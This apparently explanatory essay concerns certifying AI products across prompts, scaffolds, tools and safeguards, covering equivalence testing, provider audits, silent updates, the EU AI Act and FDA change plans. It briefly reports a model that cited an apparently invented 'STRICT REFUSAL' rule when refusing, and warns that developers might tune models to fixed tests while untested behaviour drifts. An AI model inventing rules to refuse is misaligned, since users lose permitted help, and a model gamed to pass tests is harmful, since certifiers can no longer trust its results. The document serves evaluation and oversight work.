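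A certifier can often predict whether a difference in configuration will raise or lower a capability result. In AISI's tests, for instance, models got further with more tokens. Safety rates are harder to predict. The aggressive critics that Gringras tested helped every model on TruthfulQA but hurt every model on BBQ.

The parts of a configuration can also change each other's effects. While choosing scaffolds, Gringras tried the Recursive Language Model, a scaffold in which a model works through its input by running code. A restrictive system prompt from the benchmark stopped the scaffold from working properly in all ten cases with GPT-5.2. A certifier who tested the prompt only in ordinary chat and the scaffold only with its usual prompt would have missed this.

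### Model effects, scaffold effects and interactions

The score of model m in scaffold s can be written as a sum:

score(m, s) = μ + a(m) + b(s) + i(m, s)

Here μ is the overall mean, a(m) is how far model m's average score is above or below it, and b(s) is how much scaffold s raises or lowers the average model's score. The interaction, i(m, s), is the part of the score due to scaffold s suiting model m unusually well or badly.

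Suppose a certifier has tested Heron in scaffold s₀ and wants to predict its score in s₁. If tests of other models have established b for both scaffolds, the prediction is:

score(m, s₀) + b(s₁) − b(s₀)

The error in this prediction is i(m, s₁) − i(m, s₀). A large scaffold effect is not a problem if it is the same for every model, because the certifier can correct for it. But the certifier can find the interaction only by testing Heron itself in both scaffolds. One tested configuration can stand for another only if the interaction is small compared with the margin, which is the largest error acceptable for the certificate.

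In the sycophancy results that Gringras reported, the effect of changing the scaffold differed greatly between models. Moving from direct access to map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, a mean change of +1.0. A certifier who measured Opus at 49.0 per cent with direct access and applied that mean change would predict 50.0 per cent with map-reduce, but the real score was 32.2, an error of 17.8 points. The error would have been larger if the mean had not included Opus's own result. A certifier who had only Llama 4's change would predict 67.8 per cent and be wrong by 35.6 points.

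These two models also have no common worst case, since Opus does worse with map-reduce and Llama 4 does worse with direct access. Of the four setups, map-reduce gave the lowest sycophancy score for Opus and DeepSeek and the highest for GPT-5.2, Mistral and Llama 4, although the scores for GPT-5.2 and Mistral hardly varied. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, all three models did have a common worst case, ReAct, among the four scaffolds tested, but this is weak evidence because there were only 15 tasks.

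Some interactions appear only on certain scales. Suppose a scaffold cuts the odds of a safe answer by 40 per cent for every model. A model that was safe 50 per cent of the time drops 12.5 points to 37.5 per cent, while one that was safe 90 per cent of the time drops only 5.6 points to 84.4 per cent. The effects differ in points but are equal on the logistic scale, which Hardy and colleagues used to fit their model. A certifier could also make predictions on that scale and convert them back to points. Changing the scale would not remove the interaction between Opus and Llama 4, because their results moved in opposite directions.

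The effect of a scaffold also depends on the hazard. The 0.5 per cent of the variance that Gringras attributed to scaffolds excludes their interactions with the model, the benchmark or both, which explain about 2.8 per cent. Most of the explained effect of scaffolds therefore depends on one or both of these, so a certifier should estimate the interaction separately for each requirement.

Some models' scores vary much more across setups than others'. On the three benchmarks with Gemini data, Gemini's score varied across the four setups by 6.1 points on average and 12.8 at most. DeepSeek's varied by 27.7 points on average and 47.5 at most. A few tests and a generous margin might be enough for a product family built on Gemini, but not for one built on DeepSeek.

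Model rankings carry over to a new scaffold more reliably than scores do. Ndzomga describes a model's score in a new scaffold as roughly α × (old score) + β + ε, where ε differs between models. The ranking stays the same if α is positive and ε is too small to reverse the order of any two models. The old score is a good estimate of the new one only if α is also close to 1 and β is close to 0. A test of a representative configuration is therefore better evidence that Heron outscores Egret than that Heron scores at least 70 per cent.

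Ndzomga suggests that rankings may have stayed stable because only a minority of scaffolds are tuned for one model, so averaging dilutes their effect. A certifier can take little reassurance from this when judging a single coding agent that a developer built around its own model.

### Evidence that two configurations are equivalent

Suppose Heron gives 70 safe answers out of 100 with one system prompt and 60 out of 100 with another. A significance test finds no significant difference, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. But the gap could still be real. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that developers have shrunk to save money, points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference. If "no significant difference" were enough for a certificate, a developer could get the certificate by running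 very small tests.

Equivalence testing requires evidence that the difference is small. The certifier chooses a margin δ in advance and starts from the assumption that the two configurations differ by at least δ. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), must reject both the hypothesis that the new configuration is worse by δ or more and the hypothesis that it is better by δ or more. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof. With a 5 per cent error rate for each test, the certifier can run both by checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

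The choice of margin needs a reason. Gringras used 2 points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* used 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of the standard deviation of its scores, and also reported results for margins of 5 and 7. For safety rates, the importance of a given margin depends on the starting rate. A fall from 70 to 68 per cent safe raises the number of unsafe answers by a fifteenth, but a fall from 98 to 96 per cent doubles it.

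A difference can be statistically significant and still pass the test. Across all the question sets, the 90 per cent interval for ReAct ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points. It excludes zero, so ReAct probably did lower the average score, but the whole interval is within the 2-point margin.

But the average is a poor basis for a certificate. When Gringras tested each question set separately, only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence. ReAct lost 5.2 points on the set of harmless and harmful requests, and the critic lost about 7.5 points on BBQ. ReAct's good overall result therefore couldn't support a certificate about refusals.

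An average over models can mislead in the same way. For map-reduce on the sycophancy questions, the interval ran from −1.54 to +2.07 points, which missed the 2-point equivalence margin by 0.07. With a 3-point margin, map-reduce would have passed, even though Opus and Llama 4 shifted substantially in opposite directions. The certifier therefore has to test the model named in the certificate.

### The cost of testing 120 configurations

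If two configurations really have the same safe rate p, and each answers its own random sample of n questions, the number needed is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 1.282 correspond to a 5 per cent error rate and 80 per cent power, which is the chance of demonstrating equivalence when the configurations are in fact the same. With a safe rate of 70 per cent and a margin of 2 points:

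n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.42 / 0.0004 ≈ 9,000 responses per configuration

Suppose Heron's developer offers five prompts, four tool sets, three scaffolds and two safeguard settings. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 configurations, and testing them all takes about 1.1 million responses. Doubling the margin to 4 points cuts the number of responses to a quarter.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the configurations do not differ at all. If the true difference were 1 point, still within the margin, the certifier would need about 26,000 responses per configuration. With 80 per cent power, about 24 of the 119 comparisons with a reference configuration would fail to show equivalence even if all 120 configurations were identical. The certifier would have to collect more data on those configurations or leave them out of the certificate.

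The certifier can use far fewer questions by giving every configuration the same ones. With separate samples, one configuration may happen to get more of the hard questions. Sharing questions removes this source of error, so only the questions on which the verdict changes between configurations add uncertainty. In the formula, the share of such questions, d, replaces 2p(1 − p).

Gringras compared answers to the same questions with and without a scaffold, and found that the verdict changed in 14.8 per cent of 46,354 pairs. If the answers in each pair had been unrelated, with a safe rate of 70 per cent, the verdict would have changed in 42 per cent. With d = 0.148, the certifier needs about 3,200 questions, and the total for 120 configurations falls from 1.1 million responses to about 380,000.

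How much this saves depends on the scaffold. Accounting for the shared questions made the 95 per cent interval for ReAct about half as wide, but narrowed the interval for map-reduce only from 2.0 to 1.7 points. On a control set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed the verdict on 30.9 per cent of the answers, although the average score moved by only 0.8 points. With that much change, the certifier would need about 6,600 questions. So two configurations can have nearly equal rates and still fail on different questions, which matters to a customer who mostly asks one kind of question.

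A certifier may also have too few questions. The largest set in the experiment had 817. If the verdict changes on 14.8 per cent of them, the 90 per cent interval extends about 2.2 points on each side of the measured difference, so it could not fit inside a 2-point margin even if the two scores were equal. Repeating the same questions reduces the randomness in the model's replies but gives no information about other questions. For a single model, the certifier needs a larger question set or a wider margin.

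The requirement is often one-sided, since few customers would object if a new prompt made Heron safer. The certifier can then drop the test for improvement and run what medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. This test needs about 6,500 responses per configuration if each configuration gets a separate sample of questions, or about 2,300 if they all answer the same questions.

### Ways to test fewer configurations

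Even 380,000 responses may be too many, especially if Heron has to complete a long task for each one. The table shows what a certifier could do instead for the 120 configurations, assuming a 2-point margin and 3,200 shared questions wherever the aim is to compare rates:

| Approach | Configurations tested | Responses | Better suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every configuration | 120 | about 380,000 | Rates |
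| Test the worst case for each hazard | 15 or fewer | depends on the tasks | Ceilings |
| Test two configurations from each of eight groups | 16 | about 51,000 | Rates |
| Test one change at a time | 11 | about 35,000 | Rates |

**Worst cases.** A ceiling is a claim about a maximum, so it makes sense to test the worst case. For a hacking test, the certifier can turn the safeguards off, which removes half of the configurations, and use only the most powerful of the four tool sets. That leaves 15 combinations of prompt and scaffold. The certifier should try several scaffolds, because the best one differs between models, and give each a large token budget. If no tool set includes everything in the others, the choice depends on the hazard, since a shell matters for hacking but a laboratory database may matter more for biology.

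This works less well for rates, because the worst configuration is harder to guess. Map-reduce made GPT-5.2 refuse fewer harmless requests and Llama 4 refuse fewer harmful ones, so a setup that looks good on one requirement can be the worst on the other. The certifier could run a small pilot test on all 120 configurations, then test the lowest-scoring ones thoroughly. The thorough test needs new questions, because a low pilot score may be partly due to chance. If every configuration had a true safe rate of 70 per cent and the pilot used 200 separate questions for each, the lowest would score about 62 per cent by chance.

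The certifier can also group configurations by the features most likely to matter, such as whether the tools can change anything outside the conversation, whether the safeguards are on, and whether the scaffold alters the model's input. These three yes-or-no features give eight groups. The certifier tests two configurations in each group, chosen to be as different as possible, and splits the group if their results differ by more than the margin.

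Some evidence supports grouping scaffolds by the input the model receives. In one experiment, Gringras changed map-reduce so that every worker received the whole question. The models then got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers right or safe, the same number as with direct access, and 837 open-ended ones, compared with 843 with direct access. In another test, five models reasoned at length before answering, with the question left intact. Their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, whereas ordinary map-reduce lowered their scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points. The certifier should therefore not group scaffolds by name.

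But scaffolds that leave the question intact can still affect scores differently. The critic scaffold leaves it intact, yet with it GPT-5.2 lost 11.9 points on BBQ and DeepSeek lost 9.6. The certifier should probably put scaffolds that tell a model to review its answers in a separate group. The information given to the workers also doesn't explain every loss, since restoring the answer options did not improve Llama 4's score.

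Starace recommends a smaller check: running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score is fragile. This can reveal fragility but can't rule it out. On the harder GAIA questions, a certifier who compared Opus in Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor would have found a difference of about 1 point and missed the 28-point drop with ReAct.

**Single changes.** After thoroughly testing one configuration, the certifier can change one setting at a time and compare each new version with the original on the same questions. Heron's developer offers four other prompts, three other tool sets, two other scaffolds and one other safeguard setting, so this takes ten more tests. Each comparison directly measures how much a rate changes. The approach is riskier for a ceiling, because an attacker will combine whichever changes help, and these tests don't cover combinations.

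Testing one change at a time also misses faults that occur only when two settings are combined, as when a prompt disabled the Recursive Language Model. Software testers deal with this by choosing configurations so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For Heron, 20 well-chosen configurations, or about 63,000 responses, are enough. They could still miss a fault that requires a combination of three settings, and a fault that appears in only one of the 20 may be hard to trace to a particular pair.

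### Reuel's objection to wider tests

Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in September 2026 that wider tests add variance, which is also an objection to certifying whole families of configurations. She called the result "a mess", and she thinks nobody has yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If she is right, a certificate for 120 configurations of an agent would extend a method that is already unreliable for a plain chat model.

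Outside evaluators also have little time for wider tests. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment of Astra when OpenAI agreed to five business days. In that time, a certifier could ask a model thousands of short questions, but would struggle to run long agent tasks in dozens of configurations and have people review the results.

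A narrow test keeps variation out of the result but leaves it in the product. Suppose Heron scores 80 per cent in one scaffold and 60 in another. A certifier who tests only the first can measure the 80 precisely, but that figure will be wrong for every customer who uses the second. Some of the variance is random, and more runs reduce it, but some comes from known settings such as the scaffold. A certifier who records the scaffold can report 80 and 60 separately, which makes the difference a finding rather than noise. For the same reason, Hardy and colleagues found rankings of model–scaffold pairs more reliable than rankings of models.

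Reuel's objection is much harder to answer if the certifier wants one number for a whole family. Gringras estimated that increasing the scaffolds from four to eight and the benchmarks from four to twelve would raise the reliability of a combined safety score only from 0.25 to 0.51. About half of the variation in the score would still not reflect lasting differences between models. A family certificate should therefore give a separate result for each hazard and each group of configurations, and leave out any group that the certifier had no time to test.

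## Whether the certified configuration stays in use

A certificate describes Heron as it was when the certifier tested it. The next day, the developer could swap in new weights, edit the system prompt or loosen the filter, and customers would still see the same product name at the same web address. Suppose the developer makes one change a week, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a requirement. After 50 weeks, the chance that at least one change has broken a requirement is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

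Users therefore need to know whether they are still getting the product that passed. If it has changed, someone has to decide whether it needs a new test.

### An audit of 13 providers

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, asks whether public documents allow a user or outside evaluator to connect a published safety evaluation to the product in use. The audit covered seven companies that develop models and six that host them. None met the paper's full "chain of custody" criterion, which has three parts:

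- The evaluation names the exact version that the evaluators tested.
- The API shows users an identifier for the version that is answering them.
- The provider explains which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow the scope of earlier safety claims.

Heron's evaluation might include the name "heron-2026-03-03", and the API might attach the same name to each reply, so a customer could match the two. If the developer later changed the filter, the customer could learn from the developer's published explanation whether the March results still applied.

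A provider fails the full criterion if any one part is missing, so the 13 providers may still disclose some parts. The audit covered only public documents, and a large customer may learn more through its contract.

### Four probes of deployed models

The same paper reports four small experiments on models in use. One examined replies that don't refuse but steer the user towards something safer, such as a helpline. A test that counts only refusals and harmful answers could misclassify these replies. Another compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, the internet addresses where programs send their requests. A third compared languages within one deployment, and the last repeated its tests over 30 days with settings meant to make the model give the same reply to the same prompt.

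The experiments showed that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the serving conditions, the language and the time. They were too narrow to show how common or how harmful such variation is.

The researchers could not trace the differences to a cause, because no public record tied the deployed systems to a specific evaluated version. Suppose Heron's answer to a fixed question changes on day 17. The developer may have replaced the weights, edited the system prompt, adjusted the filter or moved the model to other computers. These changes can look the same from outside, and only the provider can tell them apart by changing one and holding the others fixed.

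The language differences can exist even if the provider never changes anything. A certifier can deal with them by listing the tested languages on the certificate.

The forum post *the name is not the model* describes a case of the same difficulty. Its author requested one model by name through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosts. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a host may have added it, and the caller could not tell which. The post covers one model name and a small sample, so it shows only that this can happen.

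### What a certificate should record

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports a similar audit that names the companies. The audit covered seven hosts and nine developers that sell access to their own models. The developers published a good deal about safety, and seven of the nine gave numerical results, but outsiders could not confirm that any of those results described the model answering their requests.

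OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which dated version produced each result.

Anthropic was the only developer to name the exact version it had evaluated, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. But some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Those are the right figures for setting an upper limit on dangerous capabilities, but they do not describe the version customers use.

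The table lists what a certificate should record and what Abraham and Bucknall found about each item, with one addition on system prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes when the file changes.

| Item | What the certificate should state | What providers disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A fixed version name and, if possible, a hash | Anthropic names the evaluated version; the host Replicate gives a hash for each deployment |
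| Served version | The identifier users can see, and the dates on which it was in use | All nine developers have versioned names in their APIs; none of the seven with a chatbot says which dated version runs it |
| System prompt | The full text, or a hash and a date | Anthropic and xAI have published chatbot prompts, but outsiders cannot confirm that these are the ones in use |
| Tools and scaffold | Each tool's release and permissions, and the scaffold's release and limits | Not scored |
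| Safeguards | Each filter's version and settings, and whether it is on by default | Microsoft documents a default filter on Azure that OpenAI's own API lacks; no developer ties its usage policy to a model version |
| Hosting | The host, the endpoint and the numerical precision | Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts to state the precision |

A developer may not want to publish its filter settings, because attackers could use them. The certifier could keep the settings confidential and publish only a hash. At the next inspection, it would compute the hash again to see whether the settings had changed.

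Even when a model's weights are public, its configuration can depend on the host. Together AI states the low precision at which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq serves the same model without stating the precision. Hosts can also keep offering a model after its developer has withdrawn it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September, 143 days later. A certifier who cancelled a certificate would therefore have to notify the hosts as well as the developer.

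### Checking what is running

Some model names are designed to point to different versions over time. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. A certificate for "deepseek-chat" would soon have covered weights that the certifier had never evaluated.

Users can at least record the model name a service returns. *DatalogBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate text into the logic language Datalog, recorded it for every request. All 3,264 requests sent to "deepseek-v4-flash" came back labelled "deepseek-flash". The shorter name may refer to the same model, so the difference does not suggest that DeepSeek did anything wrong. But if the label had changed halfway through, the researchers would have known to check their results.

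Users still have to trust the provider to label the model accurately. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that a provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model, and that users who see only inputs and outputs would struggle to detect it. Replicate's hashes are more precise than names, but users still have to trust Replicate to run the file that the hash identifies. Secure hardware that signs a record of the software it has loaded could provide stronger evidence.

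A certifier can also buy access like any other customer and repeat the safety tests. Suppose Heron's chat application gave harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests when it was certified, and a new filter raises the rate to 3 in 1,000. If the certifier sends 1,000 requests and raises an alarm at four or more harmful answers, it will miss the change about 65 per cent of the time. If it sends 10,000 requests and raises an alarm at 20 or more, it will miss the change only about 2 per cent of the time, and false alarms will be rare.

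Such checks need the provider's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms of service that banned benchmarking or restricted competing uses in ways that could discourage benchmarking. The certifier should therefore secure the right to test the live product before issuing a certificate. The methods for these checks are also new. In a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as still at an early stage.

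### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties.

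Under the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that high-risk systems already on the market by their start date generally come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company with an older recruitment product may therefore have a reason to avoid improving it, or to describe a large change as a small one.

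*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 analysis by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), shows how hard it is to decide whether a change is a substantial modification. In its example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a tool that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover them.

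Smaller changes are less clear:

- The retailer uses the system for applicants to all its jobs.
- It regularly retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between demographic groups.
- It lowers the score needed for the shortlist through the vendor's settings menu, without changing any code or training data.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly.

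Whether the certified configuration stays in use depends partly on what the provider planned for in the first assessment. A provider can reduce later work by assessing a broad range of configurations at the start, much as a certifier can certify a product family instead of a single product.

CERRE recommends that the AI Office give examples of changes that do and do not count, and distinguish between changes to the model, the software around it, the safeguards and the human oversight. Software changes include new tools, scaffolds and system prompts that unlock new capabilities. These categories reflect what affects behaviour much more closely than the compute threshold for modified models, which a new prompt or scaffold can never reach.

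A change to one system can also make another, unchanged system perform worse. In CERRE's hospital example, System A estimates a patient's surgical risk before an operation, and System C uses that estimate afterwards to decide how readily to warn staff that the patient is getting worse. The maker of System A improves it using newer patient data, within the changes it planned and declared in advance. The risk scores now mean something slightly different, so System C may give worse warnings. A certificate for System C should therefore name the version of System A that supplied its inputs in the test.

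Many small updates could together amount to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require periodic checks for this, but it warns about the added burden and wants routine updates exempted. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the CERRE members that supported or gave input to the series of papers, would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification. CERRE says its work is independent, and the argument for exempting routine updates is reasonable in itself, since strict rules could delay security fixes, as with Common Criteria.

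The AI Office may be able to find some undisclosed changes itself. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the office is now solely responsible for supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models, and can demand information and carry out inspections.

### Changes approved in advance

Some AI systems continue to learn after release. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to such a system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

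The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes later without a new application. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, expects a plan to have three parts:

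- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will manage the risks.

Suppose a program marks suspicious spots on lung scans and finds 92 per cent of tumours in its original test. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the new version if it finds at least 92 per cent of tumours in a sealed test set and raises no more false alarms than the original. If the new version finds only 90 per cent, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

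The main advantage of such a plan is that the regulator approves the test and the pass mark before anyone knows the result. The AI Act also requires the provider to document the changes in advance, but it does not set out the protocol in the same detail. A plan for Heron's chat application could let the developer rewrite the system prompt, as long as each new prompt passed a fixed set of tests on refusals and medical advice.

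This works best for a narrow product with clear right answers. Doctors can confirm whether a scan showed a tumour, but no test set covers everything people ask a chat application. The planned changes also have to be specific. A plan to "move to the developer's next model" gives too little detail about what will change for a regulator to judge the risks in advance. A company that builds on Heron's API would also need the developer to promise to keep the old version available until the new one passes.

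Evaluators must run the tests on the updated version, because a good result before an update is weak evidence of how the model will behave after it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, with a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. Two models can give the same answers but have different weights, so the same retraining can change them differently.

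Updating a model's weights can also break a safety filter that nobody has changed. Some filters are classifiers that read the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated an update in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by shifting these numbers slightly. The classifier's ROC-AUC, a measure of how well it separates two kinds of input, fell from 85 to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14 per cent, so confidence scores would have given little warning. The shifts were artificial, and real updates may do less damage. Filters that read only the finished text do not depend on the model's embeddings. Still, a change plan should require retesting the filter whenever the weights change.

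A certified configuration is hardest to keep in use when the system learns continuously. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses the example of a coding assistant called CodeBot. At present, CodeBot's developer would freeze its weights, test it and release it. If CodeBot learned from each user instead, it would begin to differ from the tested version as soon as people used it. The developer could collect what CodeBot had learned and release it in tested batches, or let it learn freely within set limits and check it often. Only releasing in batches would let a certifier test each version before customers used it.

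### Triggers for a new evaluation

The AI Act's definition leaves open how large a change in behaviour has to be. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with a different duty:

| Trigger | Example for Heron | The developer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score moves past a set threshold, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears | Carry out a full new evaluation |
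| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift while the model's name stays the same | Update the documentation |
| Component | The developer changes the system prompt, filter, tools or routing | Record and disclose the change by a deadline |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because a developer knows when it has changed a component. But correcting a spelling mistake would activate it just as deleting a safety rule would, and the developer's only duty is to disclose the change. The instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts would have been logged, but perhaps only after the posts appeared. A certifier could address this by requiring a short safety test before each component change reaches users, and a full evaluation only if the short test shows a material difference.

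Abraham and Bucknall give no firm thresholds. They warn that developers might tune their models to a fixed set of tests while behaviour the tests don't cover drifts, and suggest changing the tests regularly or keeping some secret.

### Evaluators' access and the size of the update

A new evaluation need not be as thorough as the first. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators and suggests when each might be suitable.

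At the lowest level, AL1, evaluators can send the model requests and read its replies, but get little other information about it. This might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. At AL2, they get substantial information and a limited view of the model's internal calculations, such as the probability it assigns to each next word. This suits a release with a significant jump in capability. At AL3, they get comprehensive information and full access to the model's internals, and can fine-tune it. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for a step change in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

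Giving evaluators more access makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it takes up the developer's staff time and increases the risk of leaks. Matching the level of access to the update would reserve the most expensive evaluations for the models that need them.

Someone has to judge the size of an update before the evaluators have tested it. If the developer makes that judgement alone, it can call a large update minor, by mistake or to save time. The amount of retraining is also a poor guide, because giving Heron a shell is a large change that requires none. A certifier could start every update at AL1 and require more access if the results moved by more than a set amount. This would catch the addition of a shell if the tests used it, but might miss a risk that evaluators can see only by fine-tuning the model.

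### Oversight of the developer

If products change every week, a regulator could oversee the company that changes them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law on frontier AI should apply to large developers based on characteristics of the company rather than of particular models or uses. For example, the rules might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount.

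One of their reasons is that powerful AI systems combine several models with other software, so capabilities and risks increasingly come from the scaffold and from the computing power used to run the system. A rule based on how a model was trained misses both, and can quickly become outdated. They also point out that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems. A regulator could get to know ten companies much better than thousands of products.

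Oversight of the developer also covers risks that no product test can measure, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or leaking research secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still allow some requirements for models, as part of wider rules about the developer's activities. They made this argument before Ball joined OpenAI, one of the companies such rules would cover.

The EU Code already has some duties of this kind. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy, explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. An auditor could ask who is responsible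 for Heron's filter and whether that person has the resources to test every change to it. The answers would not directly measure how many harmful requests get through.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 in similar terms. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. Similar frameworks have followed in New York and Illinois.

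Recent American measures go further by involving outside bodies, but they do not all examine the same thing:

- **The White House accord of September 2026** concerns the company's internal controls, not its models or products.
- **Illinois's SB 315** provides for audits of frontier developers. Under a law modelled on SB 53, such an audit would most naturally ask whether a company follows its published safety framework.
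- **California's SB 813**, in its 2025 text, is closer to product certification. It has private bodies certify AI models and applications, and asks each body how it will set the scope and duration of a certificate and which updates will require a new one. The bodies also examine how much care the developer has taken.

A hospital could use an SB 813-type certificate to check a particular product if the certificate named the configuration. The hospital would learn from a successful audit of controls that the developer is well run, which is useful but less specific.

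### Unsafe products from sound processes

The main objection to overseeing only the developer is that a careful company can still release an unsafe configuration. Suppose Heron's developer makes 200 changes a year, five of which would break a safety requirement, and its review has a 90 per cent chance of catching each of the five. The chance that at least one reaches customers is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. An auditor could correctly report that the developer reviews every change, and a patient could still get dangerous advice because of a change the review missed.

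Supporters can reply that without the review, all five would reach customers. A product certificate issued in January would not stop a bad change in June, but a sound process applies to every change, including changes to future products. It should also help the company notice a mistake and undo it quickly.

This reply is strong for the developer's own products but weaker for products that other companies build on Heron, because the developer never reviews those companies' changes. A start-up with a powerful scaffold and a small budget would also fall below any spending threshold designed for frontier developers.

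Auditors can partly answer the objection by testing products as well as reading procedures. They could pick 20 recent changes at random from the developer's log, check that the required tests took place before each release, and rerun some of those tests on the live product. If the developer had skipped the tests for 10 per cent of its changes, a sample of 20 would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one untested change. The auditors would also have to compare the log with the live product, because a silent change may not be in the log.
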